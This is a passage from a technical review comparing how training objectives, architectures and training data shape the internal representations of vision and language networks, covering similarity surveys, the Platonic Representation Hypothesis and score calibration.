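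| Objective | Word error rate, 3 layers (%) | Word error rate, 12 layers (%) | Speaker identification, 3 layers (%) | Speaker identification, 12 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 19.4 | 14.6 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 20.2 | 17.0 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| TERA | 19.4 | 16.3 | 53.2 | 55.1 |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that architecture matters more than the objective holds for word recognition but not for speaker identification. In word recognition, the deeper architecture cuts the error rate by 3 to 5 points, while the objectives differ by at most 2.5. In speaker identification, the objectives differ by 15 to 19 points and the architectures by less than 4. The weakest method at identifying speakers is wav2vec 2.0, which draws its negative examples from the same recording.

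*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) used probes to estimate finger positions from photographs of hands, where a score of 1 is perfect. A convolutional network scored 0.405 and a transformer 0.379 when both were trained on the same ImageNet images and labels. The best networks trained without labels or with captions scored about 0.56. The paper attributes this larger gap to the training objective, but those networks also learned from far more images, and a larger labelled dataset alone raised the convolutional network's score to 0.455.

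*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that architectural family is the primary predictor of similarity. Under CKA and Procrustes, transformers trained on labels, on captions and by DINO formed one tight cluster, and convolutional networks formed a looser one. The choice of similarity measure may explain part of the disagreement. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 vision networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers trained with and without labels. RSA alone roughly divided the networks by architecture. When they combined seven similarity measures, keeping the links on which several agreed, ResNets trained without labels grouped with transformers trained without labels rather than with supervised ResNets.

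Supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers still formed separate clusters. The effect of architecture in this collection therefore depended on the objective, and a single figure for the effect of either would be misleading. MAE, a self-supervised network, grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin, which mix features of convolutional networks and transformers, although Wu and colleagues describe all the self-supervised networks as one cluster. The clusters of self-supervised networks also changed when the researchers used CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet.

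Some comparisons find little effect of either factor. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined how far vision models share representations. Architecture had no significant effect, and the objective had at most a slight effect in some matched subsets of networks. The confidence interval for architecture's effect size ran from −0.02 to 0.29, so a moderate effect remains possible.

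### Eight objectives on three graph networks

The fullest comparison so far of objectives crossed with architectures uses networks that process graphs. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio, 2026) crosses eight self-supervised objectives with three architectures on six datasets, mostly with ten random starting points per combination. In one dataset, Cora, each node is a scientific paper and each link is a citation. One architecture averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, another sums them, and the third is a transformer that attends to neighbours.

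One study ranked training objectives by how well linear probes could classify the nodes, and measured agreement between rankings from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Changing the type of linear probe barely changed the rankings (median agreement 0.93). Changing the architecture lowered the median to 0.57, and in 15 of 18 comparisons the disagreement was greater than random starting points could explain. An objective that works best on one architecture may therefore not work best on another.

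The shared training schedule also affected the rankings. When Copetti and colleagues chose the optimiser and learning rate separately for each objective, a reconstruction method rose from seventh place to second on the Cora transformer. Identical settings simplify the comparison but may put some objectives at a disadvantage.

Copetti and colleagues also found that the representations themselves tended to group by architecture rather than objective after 300 training steps. On Cora, this tendency no longer met the researchers' preset threshold after 3,000 steps. A plausible explanation is that each architecture imposes a geometry before training, which the objective then gradually changes. With random weights, the averaging network classified 73.2% of Cora's papers correctly, compared with 60.2% for the raw word features, and training raised its accuracy to 80.1% on average. On CiteSeer, another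 citation network, the untrained network scored 59.1%, below the 62.4% for raw features, and training raised its accuracy to 66.8%.

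## What do surveys of many trained vision models show?

Crossed experiments, which train every architecture with every objective, require so much computation that they usually cover few networks. A survey instead takes dozens or hundreds of trained vision networks from public collections and compares them on the same images. Surveys cover many more designs, but the researchers can't choose which objectives, architectures and training images go together. Two large surveys reached conclusions that look incompatible. Ciernik and colleagues found that the objective matters a great deal and architecture hardly at all, whereas *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither accounts for the features that vision networks share.

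### Similarity on one set of images and on another

Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 networks, of which 30 learned from class labels, 20 without labels, and 14 from images with captions. The smallest had about 12 million weights and the largest more than 1.4 billion. The 23 stimulus sets included broad collections such as ImageNet, collections of a single kind of thing such as flowers or cars, and specialised images such as satellite photographs and tissue slides. The researchers wanted to know whether two networks that are relatively similar on one set are also relatively similar on another. They proceeded as follows:

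1. On one stimulus set, compute linear CKA for every pair of networks. With 64 networks there are 2,016 pairs, so this gives a list of 2,016 values.
2. Do the same on every other stimulus set.
3. For each two sets, compute the Pearson correlation between their lists. It is 1 if the values on one set rise in a straight line with those on the other, and −1 if they fall in a straight line.

The 23 sets give one correlation for each of their 253 pairs. To study one kind of network, the researchers kept only the CKA values for pairs of networks of that kind and computed the correlations again. They call the result similarity consistency.

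Networks can be similar without being consistent, and the reverse. Here are invented CKA values for two groups of three networks:

| Pair | Group 1, on objects | Group 1, on flowers | Group 2, on objects | Group 2, on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The networks in group 1 are very similar on both sets, but the order of the pairs reverses, so the correlation is −1. The networks in group 2 are much less similar, and their CKA values change more between the sets, but the correlation is 1 because every pair's value changes by the same amount.

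The correlation averaged 0.756 over all 64 networks (standard deviation 0.124), so the relations between networks mostly carry over to new images. Image-text networks had the most similar representations. Self-supervised networks had the most consistent relations, both with each other and with other kinds of network. Consistency was lowest between image-text and supervised networks.

Relations between two convolutional networks were about as consistent as those between two transformers, and relations between one of each were slightly less consistent. Relations were also more consistent between networks of similar size than between networks of different sizes, but size mattered less than the objective. When Ciernik and colleagues plotted the networks on a map that places similar ones close together, the image-text networks and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters. They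 saw no clusters by architecture or size.

The stimulus set also mattered. Medical images and photographs of aircraft produced relations unlike those on almost any other set. With a version of CKA that emphasises short distances, the objective was still the main influence, but supervised networks were then more consistent with each other than image-text networks were.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network's features to particular categories, which makes its behaviour less predictable on images outside those categories. Alternatively, they suggest, the layer they used for self-supervised networks may be further from the network's task than the layers they used for the others.

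### Why a varied group can look consistent

The Pearson correlation depends on how much the pairs in a group differ from each other. Suppose the CKA of each pair is a stable value plus a random shift for each stimulus set. The expected correlation between two sets is then

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2+\sigma_{\text{set}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$ is the standard deviation of the stable values across pairs and $\sigma_{\text{set}}$ is that of the shifts. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05, a group whose stable values have a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a correlation of 0.94. A group of near-identical networks, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between pairs, gets 0.5, although its CKA values are exactly as steady.

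The self-supervised group includes contrastive networks, masked autoencoders, and networks trained to detect rotations or solve jigsaw puzzles made from images. Nearly all the image-text networks were trained in the same way as CLIP. Ciernik and colleagues mention the variety of self-supervised tasks as a possible reason for the high consistency. When they measured how much each pair's CKA varied across the 23 sets, some self-supervised pairs and some image-text pairs were steady, while the most variable pairs were mainly supervised. The low consistency of supervised networks therefore seems real, but the difference between self-supervised and image-text networks may largely reflect how varied the two groups are.

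A second problem is that the training objective is confounded with the training data. Sixteen of the 20 self-supervised networks learned from the standard ImageNet collection, while all 14 image-text networks learned from collections of hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. Architecture is less confounded with the objective, since 9 of the self-supervised networks and 13 of the supervised ones are convolutional, though only 2 of the image-text ones are.

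Ciernik and colleagues chose six reference networks, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of three kinds of objective: image-text, supervised and self-supervised. They measured how consistent each reference network's similarity to each group of networks was across datasets. Similarity to the self-supervised group was the most consistent, whatever the reference network's architecture or objective. Under linear CKA, even the image-text and supervised reference networks had more consistent similarity to the self-supervised group than to networks trained with their own kind of objective.

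This makes architecture and size unlikely explanations for the main result. The training data could still explain it, because the image-text ResNet-50 learned from 400 million captioned images and the other two from ImageNet. The variety of the self-supervised group could also explain it, because a varied group would produce high correlations with any reference network, which is what the researchers found.

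Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether networks that perform well have similar representations, an idea Huh and colleagues use to explain convergence. On most single-subject datasets, such as flowers and pets, pairs of networks with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no two accurate networks had dissimilar ones. This link was weakest on ImageNet out of the 23 datasets, and many pairs of accurate networks there had low CKA. Ciernik and colleagues suspect this is because networks can recognise an object in more than one way when a photograph has a rich background.

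### Looking for features that recur

Mahner and colleagues asked which features appear in network after network. They showed 162 vision networks the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network they converted the distances between photographs into similarities between 0 and 1, which gives a table *S* with a row and a column for every photograph. They then looked for a table *W* with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

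$$S \approx W W^\top$$

Mahner and colleagues call each column of *W* a dimension, and it gives every photograph a weight. A column with large weights for photographs of food and small weights for everything else makes any two food photographs similar. With 50 columns per network, there are 8,100 dimensions in all.

To compare a dimension **w** of one network with a dimension **v** of another, they squared the cosine between the two:

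$$s = \frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{v})^2}{\lVert \mathbf{w}\rVert^2\,\lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

One network might have an animal dimension with values (1, 1, 0, 0) for photographs of a dog, a cat, a cup and a spoon. A second network's dimension with values (1, 0.5, 0, 0) would match it closely, scoring 0.9. A dimension with values (1, 0, 1, 0), which groups the dog with the cup, would still score 0.25, because lists without negative numbers overlap easily.

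For each pair of networks, an algorithm matched their dimensions one to one to maximize the total score. To correct for accidental overlap, Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs in one network's table 1,000 times and recorded the score *a* that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. They replaced each score *s* with (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or with zero if that was negative. If *a* were 0.25 in the example, the score of 0.9 would become 0.87 and the score of 0.25 would become zero. The universality of a dimension is the average of its corrected scores across the other 161 networks.

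The universality of individual dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the factorisation on a single network gave a median agreement of 0.84, so no dimension could be expected to reach 1. Most networks had some dimensions that were widely shared and some that almost no other network had. The ranking of networks by average universality was similar with a different collection of photographs (rank correlation 0.81). It also closely matched a ranking by CKA (0.89), so networks with high average universality are roughly those that resemble the other networks in the survey.

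### What the shared dimensions represent

To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs with the largest weights on each of 1,059 selected dimensions. Participants judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they identified a shared concept, with or without a shared visual property.

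These judgements are somewhat noisy. A typical participant agreed with the majority label 67% of the time, and agreement was lowest for dimensions that combined concept and appearance. But a check without human raters gave the same pattern. The language model BERT's embeddings of the object names predicted universal dimensions better than network-specific ones (rank correlation 0.62 between universality and prediction accuracy). For simple image statistics such as contrast and colour, the correlation was zero.

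Removing a universal dimension worsened the reconstruction of *S* about as much as removing a network-specific one, so these widely shared dimensions don't dominate each network's geometry. Two networks can therefore share their most interpretable features and still arrange images rather differently.

The average dimension's universality also fell with depth, from 0.38 in early layers to 0.20 in the last layer before the output. This fits the finding by Kornblith and colleagues that networks with different losses have similar early layers and diverge later, although each average compares networks only at one depth. Early-layer dimensions were more universal on average, but raters saw a concept in only 17% of them.

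Object concepts may recur so often partly because most of these networks were trained to recognise objects. At least 64 of the 162 were trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet labels, and others were trained on larger sets of labels or on captions. A dimension that helps with object recognition will then look universal because so many of the networks share that objective. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours networks suited to tasks that people find useful. A collection mostly of depth-estimation networks might yield different universal dimensions.

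### Does any one factor account for universality?

To separate the influences, the researchers compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. When comparing several groups, they report omega squared (ω²), which estimates the share of the variation in universality that group membership explains. When comparing two groups, they report Hedges' *g*, the difference between the group means in standard deviations.

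| What differs | What stays the same | Networks | Effect size | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ImageNet images and labels | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Kind of task | ResNet-50, Taskonomy images | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 10 | *g* = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| SimCLR, CLIP or a combination | Vision transformer, 15 million web images | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
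| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 classes | Architecture family | 12 | *g* = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

The second row uses networks from Taskonomy, a benchmark in which networks with the same architecture learn different visual tasks from the same images. The networks that classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those for three-dimensional tasks, geometric tasks, and two-dimensional tasks such as finding edges. Among individual networks, the object classification network scored highest, 0.125 above the denoising network, which scored lowest.

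Mahner and colleagues conclude that the training objective may slightly modulate universality in some subsets, but that no single factor accounts for universality. Their results support this if it means that no factor explains everything, but they don't show that the objective has little effect. All three comparisons of objectives gave large estimates. Two were not statistically significant, but they included only nine and ten networks.

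The correction for multiple tests is partly responsible. Mahner and colleagues had specified five comparisons in advance and multiplied each *p* value by five, a standard guard against false positives. Uncorrected, the values would be about 0.013 for contrastive against other objectives, 0.086 for SimCLR against CLIP, and 0.066 for architecture. The correction is sensible when claiming an effect, but missing the stricter threshold is a poor basis for concluding that no effect exists. With nine networks in three groups, ω² would have to reach about 0.69 to pass the corrected threshold, so even an effect as large as the one for Taskonomy tasks would have failed.

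The estimate for architecture is small and comes from the largest sample, but its confidence interval runs up to 0.29, and it isn't strictly comparable with the figure of 0.60. The Taskonomy networks share an architecture and a training set, so differences between them come almost entirely from the task. The 34 convolutional networks in the architecture comparison vary in design and size, and this variation lowers the share that the type of architecture can explain. The two estimates therefore favour the objective, but less strongly than they appear to.

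### Training data as a rival explanation

Both surveys also looked at the training data, and the evidence is easier to interpret if we distinguish between changing the images and changing the task. Ciernik and colleagues compared four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. The networks trained on scenes had more consistent relations with each other than the networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that a narrower domain leaves less room for different solutions.

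This comparison involves only four networks per dataset, so each correlation within a group is based on six pairs. The datasets also differ in their labels as well as their photographs. A Places365 network must classify an image as "kitchen" where an ImageNet network would have to classify it as "toaster". Under this report's definition, the experiment therefore varies both the objective and the data.

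Four networks in Mahner and colleagues' survey provide a cleaner test because they all learned without labels, had the same architecture and objective, and differed only in their training images. Average universality was 0.056 after training on faces, 0.086 after training on scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 after training on two broad collections of objects. The face collection was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so a lack of images can't explain its low score. But there was only one network per collection, and the collections differed in more than their breadth.

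The Taskonomy networks also suggest that training images matter. Those that classify objects or scenes averaged about 0.12, compared with 0.20 for all 162 networks, even though many of the others also learned to classify objects and some had the same ResNet-50 architecture. The narrow range of the Taskonomy images is a plausible cause.

The choice of training data seems to matter much less among broad collections. Moving from 1,000 ImageNet classes to about 21,000 made no detectable difference. Seven CLIP networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different web collection, varied less in universality than seven networks picked at random from the survey (*p* = 0.009). Mahner and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of training data has little influence. The smaller variation also implies that something these seven networks share, such as the objective, architecture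 or size, accounts for part of the variation among networks in general.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) published a large comparison of vision networks and brains in *Nature Communications*. As Ciernik and colleagues summarise it, the study concluded that training data is a key driver of similarity between networks and may matter more than architecture, objective or the choice of similarity measure. Ciernik and colleagues found little effect of data in their own main survey, but they had deliberately left out networks trained on specialised or synthetic images, so the survey can't show how much such narrow training sets would change the similarity between networks.

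### Agreement with brains and people

Mahner and colleagues also tested how well each network's 50 dimensions predicted brain responses, using a linear model for each recording site in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen the same photographs. They then tested the networks against 4.6 million human judgements about which of three objects is least like the other two. Networks with higher average universality predicted both better, with correlations of 0.74 for the macaques and 0.76 for people.

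The shared dimensions seem to matter. When the researchers kept only the more universal half of each network's dimensions, the network agreed with human choices 42% of the time. With the other half, it agreed 37% of the time, and guessing would give 33%. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, similarly found, using brain scans of people, that they could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little loss of similarity to the brain.

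These results concern which features match the brain and don't settle what makes a network learn them. Mahner and colleagues write that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for agreement with brains and behaviour. They cite Conwell and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*.

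Mahner and colleagues also examined nine networks before and after further training to imitate a model that researchers had adjusted to match human similarity judgements. Average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258, and eight of the nine networks showed an increase. Agreement with human choices rose from 48% to 58%, and predictions of the macaque recordings also improved. Each network kept its architecture, so the new training target, or the images used with it, must have caused the change. This does not fit well with the view that the objective affects universality only slightly.

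### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The two surveys measure different properties, and a factor can strongly affect one and not the other. For example, two networks might be trained with labels and two with captions. If networks with the same objective match perfectly and networks with different objectives don't match at all, the objective completely determines the representation. But each network matches one of the other three, so all four have a universality of 1/3, and average universality would be the same for both objectives.

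If the four networks behaved the same way on every stimulus set, the similarities between them would be the same each time, and the consistency over all pairs would be 1. That would show that the relations are stable, but not what causes them. Finding the cause would require looking at the similarities themselves and seeing that they are high only for pairs with the same objective.

Average universality shows whether a factor makes a network more typical of the collection, but a factor can change the representation without doing that. Consistency shows whether a comparison made on one set of images holds for another. When Ciernik and colleagues call the objective crucial, they mean mainly that it matters for consistency, although their map of similar networks suggests that it also matters for similarity itself.

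Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 networks, so anyone can calculate how well each pair agrees. A more direct test would compare pairs that share only an objective, only an architecture, or only a training set with pairs that share none of them. This would apply the logic of a crossed experiment to a much larger collection of networks.

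## Do large models reach the same representation whatever their objective?

Ciernik and colleagues found clear differences between vision networks trained with labels, without labels and with captions. Huh and colleagues expect such differences to shrink as networks grow. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that all networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues compare data such as photographs and sentences to those shadows, and large networks supposedly recover the reality behind them. If the hypothesis held fully, the training objective would still matter for small networks but hardly at all for the largest ones.

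### The evidence for convergence

When Huh and colleagues grouped their 78 vision models by accuracy, the strongest models had similar representations, while those of the weak models varied more. But an average over a group can't show whether two strong models with different objectives are as similar as two with the same objective.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, although the language models had been trained without pictures. But the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The training objective also made a difference. CLIP models, which learn from captions, matched the language models best, and fine-tuning them on ImageNet labels weakened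 the match.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are better at finding the optimum of their loss. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer candidates.

The second cause leads to convergence only if different objectives have similar optima, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Some objectives have different optima. The optimum of a classification loss places all classes equally far apart, while the optimum of a contrastive loss depends on which inputs form positive pairs. A larger network would come closer to the optimum of its own loss, so two networks trained on different losses could become less alike as they grow.

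### An argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which all contrastive networks converge. The world is a sequence of events, and a positive pair consists of two observations made close together in time. As van den Oord and colleagues showed for InfoNCE, the best score for a pair depends on how much more often its members occur together than chance would predict. If the score is an inner product, the optimum is

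$$f(x_a)^\top f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where *c* is a constant and the logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. Suppose that 2% of observations show a dog and 1% a leash, and that 0.5% of pairs combine the two. The ratio is 0.005 / (0.02 × 0.01) = 25, and its logarithm is 3.2. If every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence, these frequencies are the same in both kinds of data. An image network and a text network then learn the same inner products, and so the same geometry.

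Real photographs and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech, or how a sentence could convey the experience of a solar eclipse. They found that longer, more detailed captions made the representations of language and vision models more similar, which fits the idea that missing information limits this similarity.

A more serious limit for the question of objectives is that both networks in the argument use the same kind of loss and the same rule for choosing pairs. The argument explains why the kind of data might not matter, but not why a classifier or a masked autoencoder should arrive at the same inner products. There is some evidence of similarity across objectives. Huh and colleagues derived an arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared it with the colour representations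 of two language models, one contrastive and one trained to fill in missing words. All three roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

### Scores that rise with the size of the network

The trend might also come from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common.

Width is one reason larger models can get higher similarity scores. If two networks with *d* units each have independent random activations for *n* inputs, their linear CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for networks with 1,024 units and 0.8 for networks with 4,096. The expected inner product between a unit's activations in one network and a unit's activations in the other is zero, but CKA adds up the squares of all *d*² inner products, and squares can't cancel. Trained networks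 concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their scores are inflated less, but the inflation still grows with width.

Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. There are 288 pairs of layers to compare between networks with 12 and 24 layers, but 3,200 between networks with 40 and 80, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

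Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects at once with the kind of shuffling that Mahner and colleagues used on single dimensions. They find the highest score over all pairs of layers, then shuffle the captions a few hundred times, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score after each shuffle. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They rescale the original score as Mahner and colleagues did, with the threshold as the new zero.

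Shuffling destroys only the match between pictures and captions, leaving the width, depth and spread of the representations unchanged. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the larger pair's apparent advantage disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For a score based on Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the mutual nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those items are. The remaining correlation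 of 0.45 for linear CKA could still reflect a weak trend in the overall geometry. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

Even models that share nearest neighbours may agree only coarsely. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the nearest-neighbour score falls substantially when the stimulus set grows from about a thousand items to millions, and that the remaining alignment reflects coarse similarity of meaning. In a set of a thousand pictures, a cat's nearest neighbours may be any other animals, but in a set of millions they are cats in nearly the same pose, so models must match in much finer detail to agree on them.

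### Which items are neighbours, and how far apart they are

CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in which pairs of items they cover and in whether distances count. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these differences by adding a score based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common, regardless of length. After calibration, it rose with model size, much as the nearest-neighbour score did.

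The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure. However, its tree score is partly a second measure of neighbourhoods, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Each of these links can serve at most two items, so they make up more than half of the tree. This helps to explain why the tree score's rank correlation with the neighbourhood score was 0.97.

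The researchers then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

The two lengths, $d_X$ and $d_Y$, are measured relative to the longer distances in each network, and τ here sets how strict the comparison is. With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. The calibrated neighbour score kept 86% of its value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01, and the tree score fell in nearly the same way. If all shared links differed by the same percentage, the 86% and 39% figures would correspond to differences of about 17% and 10%, so these distances match roughly across networks, but not closely. Some loss is inevitable, because a smaller τ lowers every weight. More importantly, agreement also rose less steeply with model size as the comparison became stricter.

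Two further results support convergence. Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that in newer model generations, more capable language models still agree better with vision models, provided the captions are clean and informative. This agreement remained well below that between two models of the same kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) instead compared, for each word or image class, the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly matched these directions between language and vision models. Adding a rotated word vector to one region of a picture's representation changed which object a vision-language model reported there. These findings suggest closer agreement than the distances between captioned pictures do, but they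 concern only directions tied to particular words or classes.

### A theorem about shared pairs

Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for joint-embedding objectives, the representations of separately trained networks will agree under a condition on their positive pairs. The theorem assumes a finite set of scenes *z*. An image network receives pictures $g_1(z)$ of these scenes, a text network receives descriptions $g_2(z)$, and neither receives the other's data.

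The proof is short. The image network $f_1$ gives each scene a vector $f_1(g_1(z))$, and the text network gives it a vector $f_2(g_2(z))$. The loss depends only on these vectors and on how often a positive pair joins any two scenes. If those frequencies are the same for pictures and descriptions, both networks minimise the same function. If that function also has only one minimum up to rotation, there is a rotation *Q* such that

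$$f_1(g_1(z)) = Q\,f_2(g_2(z)) \quad\text{for every scene } z$$

Several assumptions are necessary:

- Every picture and every description determines its scene completely. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows.
- Scenes are equally common in both kinds of data, and positive pairs link them with the same probabilities.
- The loss compares the two representations of a pair directly, and rotating all the representations doesn't change it.
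- The optimum is unique up to rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for exact whitening, where the optimum is the spectral solution described earlier, if the *k*-th eigenvalue of the pair graph is larger than the next. For SIGReg, the penalty they used in their experiments, they assume it.
- Both networks reach the global optimum with unlimited data and can represent any function.

In this idealised setting, architecture matters only through the number of output dimensions *k*, so the objective determines the geometry almost entirely. This makes the theorem an odd proof of the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts agreement between networks with different objectives. The theorem assumes that the networks share a crucial part of the objective, the choice of pairs.

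When the pairs differ, Balestriero and LeCun bound the disagreement. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the matrices of normalised link weights for the two kinds of pairs, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ the optimal representations, and δ the gap between the *k*-th eigenvalue of $K_2$ and the next. Then

$$\min_Q \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi_1(z) - Q\,\Phi_2(z)\rVert^2} \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2k}}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1 - K_2\rVert_2$$

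where the last factor is the largest amount by which the difference between the matrices can stretch a vector of length 1. The cups and shoes from the earlier example give an extreme case. If the image pairs usually keep the object and change the light, while the text pairs do the reverse, two networks with one output learn uncorrelated codes. Their distance is √2, about 1.41, the largest possible. The bound is 2.83, so it rules nothing out. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual error never exceeded 18% of the bound.

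### Next-token prediction as a poorer choice of pairs

Two captions of one photograph share the scene but differ in wording. Two fragments of one caption share the wording as well. Balestriero and LeCun call the first kind good views and the second kind bad views. Here they are same-scene pairs and same-text pairs. Under certain conditions a network trained on same-text pairs uses some of its dimensions to represent the wording, which no image network can match. For whitened representations, the best rotation leaves a mean squared error of at least

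$$2k\,(1-\rho)$$

where ρ measures how much of the representation the scene explains, from 0 to 1, in the network where it is lower. If a text network with 32 dimensions devotes eight of them entirely to wording, ρ is 0.75 and the error is at least 16, out of a maximum of 64.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction has the same weakness. They rewrite its loss for a context *c* and the token *y* that follows as

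$$-\,h(c)^\top w_y \;+\; \log \sum_v e^{\,h(c)^\top w_v}$$

where *h*(*c*) represents the context and $w_v$ is the output vector for token *v*. The first term pulls the context towards the token that follows it, as if the two formed a positive pair, and the second prevents collapse. A text and its continuation share an author, a style and a subject, so the network has reason to represent all of these. The formula is exact, but the conclusion about style is a heuristic, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. Next-token prediction uses different functions for its two inputs, and its optimum is unique only up to an invertible linear map, at best, and not up to rotation.

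### Experiments with different pairs

To test this, they trained the same design of text network with several objectives on captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph. They then counted the neighbours each version shared with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels or captions. The score was 0.232 for same-scene pairs, 0.132 for same-text pairs and 0.122 for next-token prediction. In a control, they gave the next-token network two captions of the same photograph one after the other, and its score rose only to 0.132. Pairing captions of the same photograph therefore helped much less when the loss did not pull their representations together.

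In each network's 32 main directions, the scene explained 80% of the representation with same-scene pairs, 66% with same-text pairs and 61% with next-token prediction. The errors after the best rotation rose in the same order, from 33.5 to 39.4 to 40.3. The minimum errors from the formula above are 12.6, 22.1 and 25.1, so wording accounts for only part of the disagreement.

Balestriero and LeCun also trained on text paired with web images. Each image had its original text and two descriptions written by an image-captioning model. The scores below are for the Wikipedia pictures used by Huh and colleagues, again with DINOv2 as the comparison.

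| Text network | Images whose texts it learned from | Same-scene pairs | Same-text pairs | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million weights | 2.16 million | 0.108 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| 33 million weights | 50 million | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| 109 million weights | 940 million | 0.184 | 0.088 | 0.111 |

The gap between the columns for same-scene pairs and next-token prediction grew from 0.037 to 0.073 with scale, whereas it should have shrunk if objectives mattered less at larger scales. The evidence covers only two small networks, but it goes against the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis.

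Next-token models improve with size. Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, scored 0.125 with 3 billion weights and 0.154 with 72 billion. The network trained on same-scene pairs scored higher, at 0.184, with 109 million weights and less than a hundredth as much training text. Taking the highest score over layers doesn't explain this gap, because the larger model has more layers and would benefit more.

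In the paper's best-known result, a same-scene network reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, and a next-token network with the same architecture reached 0.111 after 900 million, about 42 times as many. This ratio is imprecise because Balestriero and LeCun tested no earlier checkpoint of the large next-token run, which may have reached 0.109 sooner. Each same-scene sample also contains three texts, so the advantage falls to about 14 times when measured in tokens. The two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes.

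The captioning model is a bigger problem for the comparison with Qwen. It processes images with CLIP, so its descriptions carry information from training on image-text pairs. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with paraphrases by a language model that had no access to the images, the score of a small same-scene network fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Results also varied between runs. A fourth run of the large network, with a heavier SIGReg penalty, scored only 0.121, although all four runs average 0.168, above Qwen's score. The comparisons within each row of the table are more reliable, because all three networks learned from the same texts.

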